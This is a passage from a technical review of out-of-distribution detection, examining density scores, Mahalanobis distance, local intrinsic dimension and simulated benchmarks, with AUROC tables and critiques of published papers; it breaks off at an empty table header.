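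Järve and colleagues hypothesise that the features of a trained classifier are better coordinates for this purpose than pixels. They trained a diffusion model on the features of ResNet-18 networks from the OpenOOD benchmark. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data in many small steps. Following these steps along a deterministic path turns a feature vector into a point that should look like Gaussian noise. The log density of the features is the Gaussian log density of this endpoint plus a term for the change of volume along the path. Järve and colleagues tested both this full density and the endpoint's density alone.

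The table gives AUROC values for near-OOD and far-OOD data, in that order. The simple Gaussian has a diagonal covariance matrix, and the last row shows results for a nearest-neighbour detector from the benchmark.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, full density | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.76, 0.79 | 0.52, 0.64 |
| Diffusion, endpoint only | 0.89, 0.93 | 0.76, 0.78 | 0.59, 0.71 |
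| Simple Gaussian | 0.69, 0.75 | 0.70, 0.67 | 0.71, 0.77 |
| Kernel density estimate | 0.60, 0.61 | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.51, 0.51 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91, 0.93 | 0.80, 0.82 | 0.82, 0.93 |

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, density in ResNet-18's feature space comes close to the best detectors in the benchmark. The full density has an AUROC of 0.93 on SVHN, whose images get higher pixel densities than CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC is 0.86 on single images from CIFAR-100, where the typicality test on Glow missed about 80% of batches of 150 images. The results for ResNet-18 and Glow are not directly comparable, because ResNet-18 learned its features from class labels and Glow was trained without them.

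On ImageNet-200, a 200-class selection from ImageNet, the full density is barely better than guessing on near-OOD data and does worse than the simple Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model was too small or not trained well enough for so many classes. Such estimation error is plausible, since the nearest-neighbour detector does well on the same features. They also tried a score that compares the diffusion model's noise-prediction errors for the five likeliest classes. It reached 0.81 and 0.86 on ImageNet-200, but it is not a density, and the uniformity result doesn't apply to it.

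The experiments don't test whether OOD features are uniform. A high AUROC on CIFAR-10 requires only that most OOD images land where ID features are sparse, and many non-uniform distributions would also meet that condition.

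## When the data lie near a low-dimensional surface

Real data often vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. In *Estimating Distributions with Low-dimensional Structures Using Mixtures of Generative Models*, Tang and Yang (2023) give the example of photographs, which may have millions of pixels but depend mostly on a few characteristics, such as lighting and the position of the object. According to the manifold hypothesis, high-dimensional data lie on or near a flat or curved surface whose dimension k (the intrinsic dimension) is much lower than the number of coordinates d (the ambient dimension). The two dimensions affect detection in different ways.

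### A flat surface with noise around it

Suppose the ID data follow a Gaussian centred at zero, with standard deviation 1 in k directions and a much smaller standard deviation σ in the other d − k. The data form a thin layer around a flat k-dimensional surface. With exact parameters, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = x₁² + ... + x_k² + (x_{k+1}² + ... + x_d²)/σ².

For ID points, D² again has mean d and standard deviation √(2d), whatever k is.

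OOD points may lie a fixed step ε off the surface in one direction. This adds (ε/σ)² to the average D², like a fixed shift of length r = ε/σ in the earlier example, so the noise of √(2d) eventually exceeds it as d grows. OOD points may instead have extra noise, with standard deviation τ, in every off-surface direction. This adds (d − k)(τ/σ)², which grows in proportion to d, so separation improves like √d. OOD points may also stay on the surface but lie a distance s further along it. This adds only s², because ID data vary widely along the surface.

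The table gives the AUROC of D², calculated for k = 10, σ = 0.01, ε = 0.1, τ = 0.003 and s = 3.

| d | Step of 0.1 off the surface | Extra noise of 0.003 off the surface | Shift of 3 along the surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | above 0.9999 | 0.52 |

The step off the surface is thirty times shorter than the shift along it, but it is much easier to detect because it is ten standard deviations long. The extra noise increases the off-surface standard deviation by 4%, which is hard to detect when there are 90 off-surface directions but easy when there are 9,990.

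Intrinsic dimension has almost no effect on these results. Mahalanobis distance rescales every direction to the same spread, so the surface directions count no more than the noise directions. For the shift along the surface, a likelihood ratio that uses the direction of the shift has an AUROC of 0.983 at every d. A detector given the location of the surface but not the direction of the shift can measure distance along the surface and ignore the other directions. Its AUROC is 0.86, which depends on k but not on d.

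OOD data can also have less off-surface noise than ID data, which reverses the density score, as in the example of the narrower OOD Gaussian. The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) describes how this can happen in normalizing flows, the family of invertible networks that includes Glow. Directions of low variance dominate the likelihood, so OOD data that lie closer to the peak in those directions can get higher likelihoods than the training data.

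### Why one scale for all directions misses a small step

Euclidean distance uses the same scale in every direction. At d = 1,000, the squared distance of an ID point from the mean has an average of 10.1, of which 10 comes from the surface directions, and a standard deviation of about 4.5. The off-surface step adds only 0.01 and the extra noise 0.009, so Euclidean distance detects neither better than chance (AUROC 0.50). The shift along the surface adds 9, which gives an AUROC of 0.86 at all three values of d. Euclidean distance behaves as if the data had only k dimensions, which helps it detect a shift along the surface, but it can't detect a small step off the surface.

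Correct scaling does not always improve OOD detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that, in one case, moving a fitted Gaussian's covariance towards the identity matrix made it a worse model of the ID data but steadily improved OOD detection, possibly because the OOD data differed mainly in directions where the ID data vary widely.

Kernel and nearest-neighbour scores have the same difficulty as Euclidean distance. With 10,000 training points and k = 10, the nearest neighbour of a typical ID point is about 1.5 away along the surface. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step of 0.1 at right angles to the surface lengthens this distance by only about 0.2%, much less than the distance varies between ID points. The same step lowers a kernel estimate with bandwidth 1 by about 0.5%. Bringing the nearest neighbour to within 0.1 would take about 15ᵏ times as many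 training points, or 600 billion times as many for k = 10, whatever the ambient dimension.

A kernel with bumps narrowed to 0.01 in the off-surface directions is much more sensitive to the same step, which lowers its average estimate by a factor of about 70 billion. Noise in the other off-surface directions also changes the estimate by large factors, so even the exact density has an AUROC of 0.93 rather than 1 at d = 1,000.

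Stone (2026), in *PTED*, makes a similar point about tests that compare two whole samples. His test uses the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between points of different samples minus the average distances within each sample. He warns that a small step off the surface can be obvious to the eye but leave these distances almost unchanged, and that when samples differ in only a few coordinates, variation in the others dilutes the difference. Yet with 2,048 images in each sample, the test detected a small amount of white noise added to every pixel of MNIST digits. This resembles the pattern in the first two columns of the table, although averaging over thousands of images also helps here.

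Stone shows that when one sample is a single point, his test reduces to ranking points by their total distance to the other sample. The test then has no second sample to average over, and is another distance score with one scale. He mentions rescaling the data as an option. Another option is to use neural network features, whose dimensions are each more informative, but this can discard the direction in which the samples differ.

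### Why data on a surface have no ordinary density

If σ is zero, all the probability lies on a surface that has no volume in d-dimensional space. An ordinary density would have to be zero off the surface and infinite on it, as Kendrick (2025) points out in *Density Estimation on Rectifiable Sets*.

A fitted model can approach this limit by concentrating its density more and more tightly around the surface. In the Gaussian example, the density at a typical ID point is proportional to σ^(−(d−k)), so with d = 1,000 and k = 10, halving σ raises the log density by 990 · ln 2, or about 686. If the training data lie exactly on the surface, a model can raise their likelihood without limit by shrinking σ. Misplacing the centre by 3 units along the surface lowers the log density by an average of only 4.5. Tightening around the surface can therefore raise the training likelihood far more than learning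 how the data are distributed along it.

If ID and OOD data lie exactly on surfaces that never touch, optimal separability is perfect, however small the gap. Total variation distance, the largest difference in any region's probability under two distributions, is then at its maximum of 1. Tang and Yang note that total variation and KL divergence are unsuitable for measuring how close such distributions are. They instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. This distance shrinks as the surfaces approach each other.

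A density can still be defined per unit of length, area or k-dimensional volume along the surface. Kendrick estimates it with an ordinary kernel estimator that divides by h^k instead of h^d. For surfaces that are smooth almost everywhere and densities that are twice differentiable, he proves that the mean squared error is of order n^(−4/(k+4)), so the exponent no longer depends on the ambient dimension d. Earlier work had established this rate for smooth surfaces without corners or crossings. Kendrick extends it to sets such as sparse vectors, in which only k coordinates are nonzero. With k = 3 and d = 50, halving the mean squared error takes about 3.4 times as many points, compared with about 12,000 times as many at the ordinary rate.

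To test this, Kendrick generated vectors with three nonzero coordinates in ambient dimensions of 5, 10 and 50. He estimated their density from 100 to 10,000 training points, repeating each experiment ten times. The error curves had the same shape in all three dimensions, as the theory predicts. However, errors that shrink at the same rate can still differ in size. Each choice of three coordinates defines a different three-dimensional plane. There are ten such planes in five dimensions but 19,600 in fifty, so at d = 50 even 10,000 training points average only about one for every two planes. The true density on each plane is also very small, so a small absolute error can be large relative to it.

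Dividing by h^k does not by itself affect OOD detection, because it multiplies every estimate by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. The improvement comes from the narrower bandwidth used with it. With n = 10,000 and ignoring constants, the recommended bandwidth is 0.27 for k = 3, compared with 0.84 for the ordinary estimator in 50 dimensions. But 0.27 is still too wide to reliably detect a step of 0.1 off the surface. A bandwidth of 0.1 would require ten million training points.

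### High density with little probability

A model's density can also concentrate around several surfaces of different dimension. It can then be much higher near the lower-dimensional ones, even if almost none of the probability lies there. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) uses this to explain why models trained on complex images give higher likelihoods to simpler images.

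They illustrate this with a three-dimensional mixture of two well-separated Gaussians. The ID component is wide in two directions and narrow in the third, like a sheet. The OOD component is wide in one direction and narrow in the other two, like a thread. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 in the wide directions and one millionth in the narrow ones, and only one sample in 10,000 comes from the thread. The density at the centre of the thread is then about 100 times higher than at the centre of the sheet, because being narrow in one more direction raises the density by a factor of a million, which outweighs the thread's low probability. If the surfaces differed by ten dimensions instead of one, that factor would be a million to the tenth power.

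Local intrinsic dimension (LID) is the dimension of the surface that contains a given point. It is 2 on the sheet and 1 on the thread. The probability inside a small ball around a point grows roughly as the ball's radius raised to the power of the LID. Kamkari and colleagues therefore argue that a region contains substantial probability only if both its density and its LID are high.

This also explains why the reversal happens in only one direction. If a model trained on house numbers gave high density to a higher-dimensional surface of CIFAR-10 images, it would also give that surface substantial probability, so it would generate such images. A model can give high density to a lower-dimensional surface and still almost never generate samples from it.

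The geometry explains how this can happen, but not why a model trained on CIFAR-10 would have a density peak at images of house numbers, which it was not trained on. To explain that, Kamkari and colleagues cite the earlier finding that flows respond to local pixel patterns common to many kinds of images. They suspect that diffusion models behave similarly.

### Estimating the dimension and setting the thresholds

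Kamkari and colleagues estimate LID from the trained model, because an OOD image may have no training points nearby from which to estimate it. A flow turns a noise vector into an image. They compute how far the image moves when the noise vector moves slightly in each of d perpendicular directions. These amounts are the singular values of the map's Jacobian matrix. The LID estimate is the number of directions for which the image moves by more than a cutoff.

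A diffusion model can be used to estimate the local intrinsic dimension (LID) at an image. The method adds a little noise to the image many times and, for each noisy copy, uses the network to estimate the direction in which the log density increases most steeply. These directions point back towards the surface, so together they span the off-surface directions. Subtracting the number of linearly independent ones from d, the number of pixel values, gives the LID. The method needs more than d noisy copies, or over 3,072 for one CIFAR-10 image.

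No single cutoff worked well on every dataset. Kamkari and colleagues therefore choose it so that the average estimate on 80 training images matches the result of local principal component analysis, which counts the main directions of variation among neighbouring training points. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.730 with a fixed cutoff to 0.936. In their tests on artificial data with 800 coordinates and between 50 and 200 intrinsic dimensions, the estimates settled at the correct dimension over a range of cutoffs.

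Their detector accepts an input as ID only if both its likelihood and its LID are high enough. Unlike the ordinary density score, it also rejects inputs with high likelihood but low LID. The table compares the AUROC of the likelihood alone with that of the two-part rule.

| ID and OOD data | Flow, likelihood | Flow, two-part rule | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, two-part rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
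| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.146 | 0.949 | 0.087 | 0.747 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The improvement is large when the OOD images are much simpler than the ID images. It nearly disappears for CIFAR-100, whose images are about as complex as those of CIFAR-10, so the two datasets hardly differ in dimension. The rule also keeps the likelihood's good performance in the easy direction, with SVHN as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD. In the same comparison, the complexity correction based on image compression lowered the flow's AUROC on that pair from 0.987 to 0.771.

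These AUROC values are somewhat optimistic because Kamkari and colleagues choose the thresholds using the test data, including the OOD points. Many pairs of thresholds accept the same share of ID points, and for each share of errors they use the pair that performs best. This guarantees that the rule does at least as well as either score alone. In the four flow comparisons for which they also report LID alone, the rule only matches the better of the two scores. LID alone has an AUROC of 0.936 from CIFAR-10 to SVHN but 0.014 in the opposite direction, where the likelihood has 0.987. Someone without OOD data would have to fix both thresholds in advance and would lose some performance. The rule still has an advantage over reversing the density score, because a low value of either quantity always counts against the input, so nobody has to guess when to reverse the score.

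The best support for the explanation comes from images that the models generated. A flow trained on MNIST separates real digits from FashionMNIST perfectly by likelihood, but the AUROC is 0.007 when the test uses digits the flow generated instead of real ones. A poor fit to the training data cannot be the cause, because the generated digits are samples from the flow's own distribution, and the flow computes the density of that distribution directly. The two-part rule raises the AUROC to 0.999. Kamkari and colleagues do not explain why the models give their own samples such low likelihoods.

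The method also applies only to flows and diffusion models, and the diffusion-based estimates of LID on images differ greatly from those of older methods. Kamkari and colleagues suggest that the method still works because detection needs only the correct ranking.

### Later work on local intrinsic dimension

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, offer a much faster estimator called FLIPD. It estimates the surface's dimension, k, from how quickly the density falls when noise is added to the data. For small noise with standard deviation s, the log density at a point on a k-dimensional surface in d dimensions is approximately (k − d) ln s plus a constant. On a ten-dimensional surface in 1,000 dimensions, each doubling of the noise lowers the log density by about 686. A diffusion model already describes the data at many noise levels, so FLIPD can compute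 the rate from a single model.

FLIPD's estimates on images change with the network architecture, so they are hard to interpret as literal dimensions. They still correlate with the image's compressed PNG size. LID and image complexity may therefore be two measures of much the same property, which makes it hard to distinguish the geometric explanation of the reversal from the complexity explanation. Work on the estimation problem continues, for example in *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026).

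Some detectors treat a high LID, not a low one, as the sign of OOD data. Udayangani, Erfani and Leckie (2025) do this in *SupLID*, which looks for unfamiliar objects in road scenes. They estimate LID from the distances r₁, ..., r_m between a point and its m nearest ID neighbours in a network's feature space:

LID ≈ −1 / [ (1/m) · Σ ln(r_i/r_m) ].

If a point on a line has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, its LID estimate is 1.7. Moving the point 10 units off the line makes the four distances nearly equal and raises the estimate to 26, so high values indicate points that lie off the ID surface. Kamkari and colleagues' estimator instead measures the dimension of the model's own surface around the point, and low values indicate simpler data. The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities that share the name LID. Udayangani and colleagues combine LID with the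 classifier's confidence, partly because LID is local and can miss parts of an object.

*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) instead uses the flow to convert inputs back into the noise from which it would generate them, then tests how well this noise fits the expected normal distribution.

Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, trained flows on 47 tabular datasets and found that the reversal was rare. The flow's likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.858, the highest of 14 methods. They attribute the rarity of the reversal to lower dimension and weaker correlations between features. Most of the datasets have fewer than 100 features, and their intrinsic dimension is closer to the ambient dimension than it is for images. This fits the geometric account, because the density can spike less when there are fewer off-surface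 directions.

However, their definition of the reversal is narrow. A case counts only if most rival methods outperform the flow, and each of those does so by more than a set margin. On the yeast dataset, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5 and seven of 13 rivals did better, but the case did not count because one of the seven was ahead by only 0.0002. Most of the rivals scored below 0.5 too. The contrast between tables and images may also partly reflect a difference between models. Kim and colleagues used NICE, an early flow that stretches volume by the same factor everywhere, so its densities vary only with the length of the noise vector. Glow and the flows that Kamkari and colleagues trained can compress volume more in one region than in another, which can make their densities spike.

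## What simulated benchmarks isolate

Changing the dimension of real data nearly always changes something else too. For example, when Maciejewski and colleagues compared two image networks, Euclidean distance detected near-OOD data better in the network with 2,048 features than in the one with 1,664. But the smaller feature set came from a network that also had a different design, had to separate a hundred classes instead of ten, and learned each class from a tenth as many images. This comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the 384 additional features.

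Using a single dataset doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. Dropping features from one network keeps the images and classes the same, but the result depends on which features are dropped. Enlarging a photograph by interpolation raises the ambient dimension as much as taking it at a higher resolution, but only the higher resolution adds real detail.

In a simulation, researchers can change the dimension d while holding other quantities fixed, but they can't hold all of them fixed at once. Which ones they fix largely determines how separability changes with d. The table lists the main options for Gaussian data.

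| Held fixed as d grows | Optimal separability | Density score |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the total shift, same direction for all OOD points | Constant | Falls towards chance |
| Length of the total shift, new random direction for each OOD point | Falls | Falls equally |
| Shift in every coordinate | Rises | Rises |
| Intrinsic dimension, with both groups on the same flat surface and no noise around it | Constant | Constant, if the density is measured along the surface |
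| Number of training points, n | Unaffected | A fitted density falls towards chance as d approaches n |
| Training points per coordinate, n/d | Unaffected | A fitted density loses a constant factor |

The last two rows concern only the estimate, so each can be combined with any of the first three. If there is noise around the surface, the trend depends on how the OOD points leave the surface, even when the intrinsic dimension is fixed.

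### Three controls that locate the cause

A simulation has another advantage, which is that its author knows both distributions. This makes it possible to run three scores on the same test points:

1. The likelihood ratio. If its AUROC falls as d grows, the data themselves have become harder to separate.
2. The true ID density. If it does worse than the likelihood ratio, the difference is the cost of not knowing the OOD distribution.
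3. A density fitted to a finite sample. Any further loss comes from estimation.

The next table applies them to a shift of 0.3 in every coordinate, with a Gaussian fitted to 5,000 training points. The AUROC values come from the formulas in earlier sections.

| d | Likelihood ratio | True ID density | Fitted density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 2,500 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
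| 4,000 | 1.00 | 0.997 | 0.89 |
| 4,900 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.67 |

The fitted density is no better at d = 4,900 than at d = 100. Nearly all of the loss comes from the score at d = 100 and from the estimate at d = 4,900. Between these dimensions, the AUROC rises until d is half the number of training points and then falls. Increasing the dimension would therefore appear to help in a simulation that compared only d = 100 with d = 2,500, and to hurt in one that compared only d = 2,500 with d = 4,900.

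Few published simulations include all three controls. Maciejewski and colleagues, for example, tested only fitted detectors, although most of the loss in their simulation comes from the density score.

### Many classes around one OOD cloud

Of the simulations, Morteza and Li's most directly supports the claim that higher dimension makes OOD detection harder. Their ID data consist of k classes, each a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction. The class means lie at distance r from the origin in k perpendicular directions. The OOD data come from another Gaussian with the same variance, centred at the origin, so its mean is equally far from every class mean.

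Their score, called GEM (Gaussian mixture based energy measurement), is

GEM(x) = log Σ exp( −½ |x − μ_i|² ),

where the sum runs over the class means μ_i. With several classes of equal size and equal spread, this is the log of the ID density plus a constant. The simulation uses the true means and covariance, so it tests the true ID density, the second of the three controls.

The dimension experiment fixed r at 10 and raised d from 100 to 1,000, with either 10 or 100 classes. FPR95, averaged over five runs, rose with d in both cases and was higher with 100 classes. The paper concludes that higher dimension can be a key factor in making OOD detection harder.

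The fixed total shift is enough to explain this result. The other class means are too far away to affect an ID point's score, so each class behaves like the single ID cloud in the earlier example. An OOD point's squared distance from any particular class mean averages d + 100, and the extra 100 stays the same while the noise grows.

The number of classes matters because GEM depends mostly on the nearest class mean, which tends to be closer to an OOD point when there are more classes. The squared distance to that mean exceeds d by an average of 100 with one class, 69 with 10 classes and 50 with 100 classes. The table gives the resulting FPR95, calculated with the same normal approximation as before.

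| d | 1 class | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% |
| 500 | 10% | 30% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 29% | 54% | 70% |

Both trends match those Morteza and Li found. At d = 1,000, increasing the number of classes from one to ten raises FPR95 by 25 percentage points, so part of the apparent effect of dimension in this simulation is due to crowding.

The trend would reverse if the size of each nonzero coordinate of the class means were held fixed instead of r. With 10 classes, each class mean has 10 nonzero coordinates at d = 100 and 100 at d = 1,000. Because r stays at 10, the size of each nonzero coordinate falls from 3.2 to 1. If it stayed at 3.2, r would grow to 32 and FPR95 at d = 1,000 would be practically zero.

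### Why the gap in mean scores is misleading

Morteza and Li instead argue that the detector may mistake OOD points for ID points as d grows, because OOD points from N(0, I_d) have an average squared length of d and so move away from the origin. But ID points move away from their own class means at the same rate. The average squared distance from an OOD point to each class mean also grows with d, so moving outward doesn't bring OOD points closer to any class.

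Their theory measures detection by a gap D, which is the average of exp(GEM) over ID points minus its average over OOD points. For this simulation, the gap has an exact formula:

D = 2^(−d/2) · [ 1 + (k − 1)·e^(−r²/2) − k·e^(−r²/4) ].

With r = 10 the bracket is practically 1, so D is about 10^(−15) at d = 100 and 3 × 10^(−151) at d = 1,000. D would shrink just as fast if the shift grew with d and detection became perfect, because the factor 2^(−d/2) multiplies the scores of both groups. The ratio of the two averages doesn't depend on d, and with 10 classes the ID average is about seven billion times the OOD average.

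The ratio can be this large even with an FPR95 of 54% because the averages depend on points that almost never occur. At d = 1,000, nearly all ID points have a squared distance of about 1,000 from their class mean, give or take 45. But the score falls so steeply with distance that points at a squared distance of about 500 determine its average. The same conflict between high density and low probability makes the densest point of a Gaussian atypical.

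Morteza and Li also use D to explain why more classes make detection harder. The formula's value falls as k rises, but going from 10 classes to 100 lowers it by only about one part in a billion, which is too little to account for a rise in FPR95 from 54% to 70%.

The main theorem bounds the average OOD score and the gap D in terms of the distance r between the means. The first bound is informative only if most OOD points lie within r/2 of their own mean. Since they typically lie √d away from it, r must be greater than about 20 at d = 100 and 63 at d = 1,000. With r = 10, the bound on the average OOD score is larger than k, which no score can exceed. The bound on D is 50 for 10 classes, although D cannot exceed 10. The theorem is correct, but it gives no information about the dimension experiment.

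### A score that ignores the extra dimensions

The missing control in this simulation is the likelihood ratio. Dividing the ID density by the OOD density cancels the term |x|², which leaves

log Σ exp( μ_i·x − r²/2 )

apart from a constant. This depends only on the position of x along the k class directions. An ID point lies at about 10 along the direction of its own class, while an OOD point lies near 0 along all of them. Even with 100 classes, FPR95 is practically zero in every dimension. The data remain as separable as they were, and the whole loss comes from using the density as the score.

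This likelihood ratio also appears in the paper as an energy score, a common detector that combines a classifier's raw outputs for the classes in the same way that GEM combines distances. Morteza and Li give an example of a good classifier whose outputs are μ_i·x − r²/2, and they point out that its energy score doesn't follow the ID density and is therefore not always optimal. In their own simulation, however, this energy score is optimal and GEM fails.

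The match depends on where the simulation puts the OOD data. With the OOD cloud at the origin, ID and OOD data differ only in the directions that separate the classes. If the cloud were instead shifted perpendicular to those directions, GEM could detect a large enough shift, but the energy score could not. On real images, averaged over six OOD sets, the energy score had a lower FPR95 than GEM with CIFAR-10 as ID data (33% against 37%) but a higher one with CIFAR-100 (74% against 57%).

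### Thin directions in the phepy benchmark

The simulation of Morteza and Li has equal spread in every direction. Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues (2026), in *phepy*, a software package for comparing detectors, instead test whether a detector notices a direction in which ID data do not vary. Their benchmark has three toy examples:

- In the first, two groups of training points lie along a line in the plane, and points off the line are OOD.
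- In the second, the training points lie around a wavy circle, and points inside or outside it are OOD.
- In the third, called the haystack, the training points follow a ten-dimensional normal distribution, except that one feature always has the same value. A point with any other value in that feature is OOD.

The paper shows the results as images without AUROC values. The table summarises them.

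| Detector | Line | Circle | Haystack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | Blurred | Fails | Fails |
| Mahalanobis distance | Good | Fails | Fails |
| Local Outlier Factor | Good | Good | Better, but still fails |
| Gaussian process | Good | Good | Good |
| Autoencoder, squared error | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Autoencoder, Mahalanobis distance of errors | Good | Poor | Nearly ideal |

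A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the training data. A Gaussian process predicts a target value from the inputs and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which tends to be high far from the training points. The computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of training points, so Krumbiegel and colleagues had to use a subsample for the haystack. An autoencoder is a network that passes each input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it, and a large reconstruction error suggests that the input is OOD. The narrow layer has a single unit in the table's autoencoders, and widening it to two or eight units improved the results on the circle.

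Mahalanobis distance fails on the circle because a single Gaussian fitted to a ring is centred in the empty middle, so points there score as the most in-distribution. High dimension does not cause this failure, since the circle lies in a plane.

The haystack result is more surprising. Krumbiegel and colleagues attribute it to Mahalanobis distance performing badly in higher dimensions, but ten dimensions are few for a fitted Gaussian. The squared distance for ID points averages 10, with a standard deviation of 4.5. If the constant feature had a standard deviation of 0.001 instead of zero, a deviation of 0.1 would add 10,000 to the squared distance, and detection would be perfect.

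A likelier cause is the zero variance, which leaves the covariance matrix without an inverse, so software has to substitute something for the inverse. One common substitute, the pseudo-inverse, gives zero weight to any direction with zero variance, so the detector would not use the only feature that matters. Adding a tiny positive number to every variance would instead make the detector extremely sensitive to that feature.

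The last row of the table supports this explanation. The detector in that row applies Mahalanobis distance to the autoencoder's ten reconstruction errors and nearly matches the ideal detector in the same number of dimensions. A network rarely reproduces a constant feature perfectly, so its errors in that feature should have a small but positive variance, and the covariance matrix should be invertible.

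Krumbiegel and colleagues also trained ordinary two-class networks on ID points and artificial OOD points. When the artificial points were random noise, the network failed on the haystack because the noise overlapped with the ID data. Moving the artificial points to just outside the ID region worked better on the toy examples, but finding the right distance took repeated adjustment during training.

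The benchmark doesn't vary the number of ordinary features, so it can't show how these results depend on dimension. A simple extension would be to add more ordinary features while keeping one feature constant. For Euclidean distance from the mean, a deviation of 3 in the constant feature gives a calculated AUROC of about 0.93 with nine ordinary features and 0.67 with 99. A method that handles the covariance matrix correctly would detect the deviation in both cases.

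### Adding uninformative variables to a mixture

*AutoSciDACT* (Bright-Thonney, Reissel and colleagues, 2025) varies the number of dimensions. Its method looks for a small number of anomalies in a large scientific dataset. It first trains a network to compress each data point to four numbers, so that points from the same known class are close together and points from different classes are far apart. It then tests whether the compressed data differ from a reference sample.

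Each simulated dataset contained Gaussian clusters in a few meaningful dimensions, plus between 0 and 30 variables of uniform noise. The whole space was rotated at random so that no single recorded coordinate was purely noise. One cluster served as the anomaly and was excluded from the network's training data. There were about 100 random mixtures for each setting, 3,870 in all.

In the experiment on noise variables, anomalies made up 0.6% of a dataset with 10,000 ordinary points. The result is a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a dataset differs from what one would expect without anomalies. One test, which adds up the Mahalanobis distances of all points, quickly lost sensitivity on the raw data as noise variables were added, but stayed sensitive on the four compressed numbers with up to 30 noise variables.

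By a rough calculation, adding 30 uniform noise variables to four meaningful Gaussian dimensions halves the Z-score on raw data. Scaled to unit variance, each uniform variable adds 0.8 to the variance of a point's squared distance, and each Gaussian variable adds 2. The noise therefore raises the variance from 8 to 32, which doubles the standard deviation and reduces a Z-score of 3 to 1.5.

Bright-Thonney and colleagues also approximated the likelihood ratio in the simulation by training a classifier on the raw data with labelled examples of the anomaly. Noise variables did little harm to this classifier either, so the information was still in the raw data, and the loss came from the distance score or from fitting it.

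Compression works well in this simulation because the held-out cluster differs from the known classes in the same directions that separate those classes from each other, and the network learns those directions. The network covered the relevant space only with at least four classes. With many more classes, sensitivity declined gradually as the clusters crowded the four-dimensional space. If the anomaly had been an unusual value in one of the noise variables, nothing in training would have led the network to keep that variable, and the raw Mahalanobis distance might have done better.

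A Z-score for a whole dataset is not comparable with an AUROC for single points, because the 60 anomalies in this experiment can together produce a clear deviation even if most of them can't be identified individually.

### When kernel methods lose their lead

In *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026) compare detectors in 5, 10 and 200 dimensions. Conformal inference methods, such as the one based on Vovk's idea, limit false alarms by ranking each test point among ID points. Here, they limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged points that are really ID, to 5%. They measure success by power, the share of OOD points flagged.

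The ID data follow a standard normal distribution. Some OOD points have the same spread but a shift of μ in every coordinate. The others have a shift of −2 in every coordinate and half the standard deviation. OOD points are much more common in some stretches of the test sequence than in others, and the proposed method uses this pattern to focus its search. Each experiment has 3,000 test points and 1,000 points for training the score, and the results are averages over 500 repetitions.

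All methods kept the false discovery rate below 5% in every dimension, but their power changed places:

- In 5 dimensions, kernel density estimates gave the highest power.
- In 10 dimensions, random forests took the lead. They learn to distinguish known ID points from a mixture that contains the unlabelled test points.
- In 200 dimensions, the kernel methods were clearly behind, and a one-class support vector machine was the best choice for the proposed method.

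Because the shift per coordinate is fixed, the problem becomes easier as dimension grows. For μ = 0.5, the AUROC of the likelihood ratio rises from 0.79 in 5 dimensions to nearly 1 in 200, and that of the true ID density rises from about 0.6 to 0.94. The kernel methods must therefore fall behind because of estimation, not because of the data or the density score. Sun and colleagues also attribute the gap to kernel estimates becoming unstable.

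The use of kernels does not fully explain these failures in high dimension. A one-class support vector machine with a bell-shaped kernel also scores a point by a weighted sum of bumps placed on training points. Wide bumps rank points from a round Gaussian almost correctly, so the width of the bumps may matter more than the use of kernels. Some of the kernel methods also divide one estimated density by another, which adds a second source of error.

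Because every case uses 1,000 training points, raising the dimension from 5 to 200 also cuts the number of points per coordinate from 200 to 5. Repeating the 200-dimensional case with 40,000 training points would keep the ratio at 200 and show how much of the decline comes from the shortage of data.

The ranking of methods is more informative here than the level of power, because power is plotted against μ separately for each dimension and the same μ is a much larger total shift in 200 dimensions than in 5. Sun and colleagues also found that random forests outperformed kernel methods on real network traffic with 80 features, where the OOD data were cyberattacks. This agrees with the simulation, but a single real dataset can't show that the number of features was the reason.

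### What Gaussian simulations leave out

Nearly all of these simulations use Gaussian clouds with independent noise in each coordinate. Because the noise is independent, the random variation in squared distance grows only like √d, so a small difference in every coordinate stands out once d is large enough. In real data, coordinates often share a source of variation. For example, a change in lighting affects every pixel of a photograph at once.

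A small change to the model removes the benefit of dimension. Suppose each point's noise, ID or OOD, is multiplied by its own random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and the OOD points are still shifted by 0.3 in every coordinate. The random factor gives the squared distance a standard deviation of about 0.2d. At d = 10,000 this is 2,000, compared with 141 without the factor, while the shift adds only 900 to the squared distance.

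| d | Density score, independent noise | Density score, shared factor |
|---|---|---|
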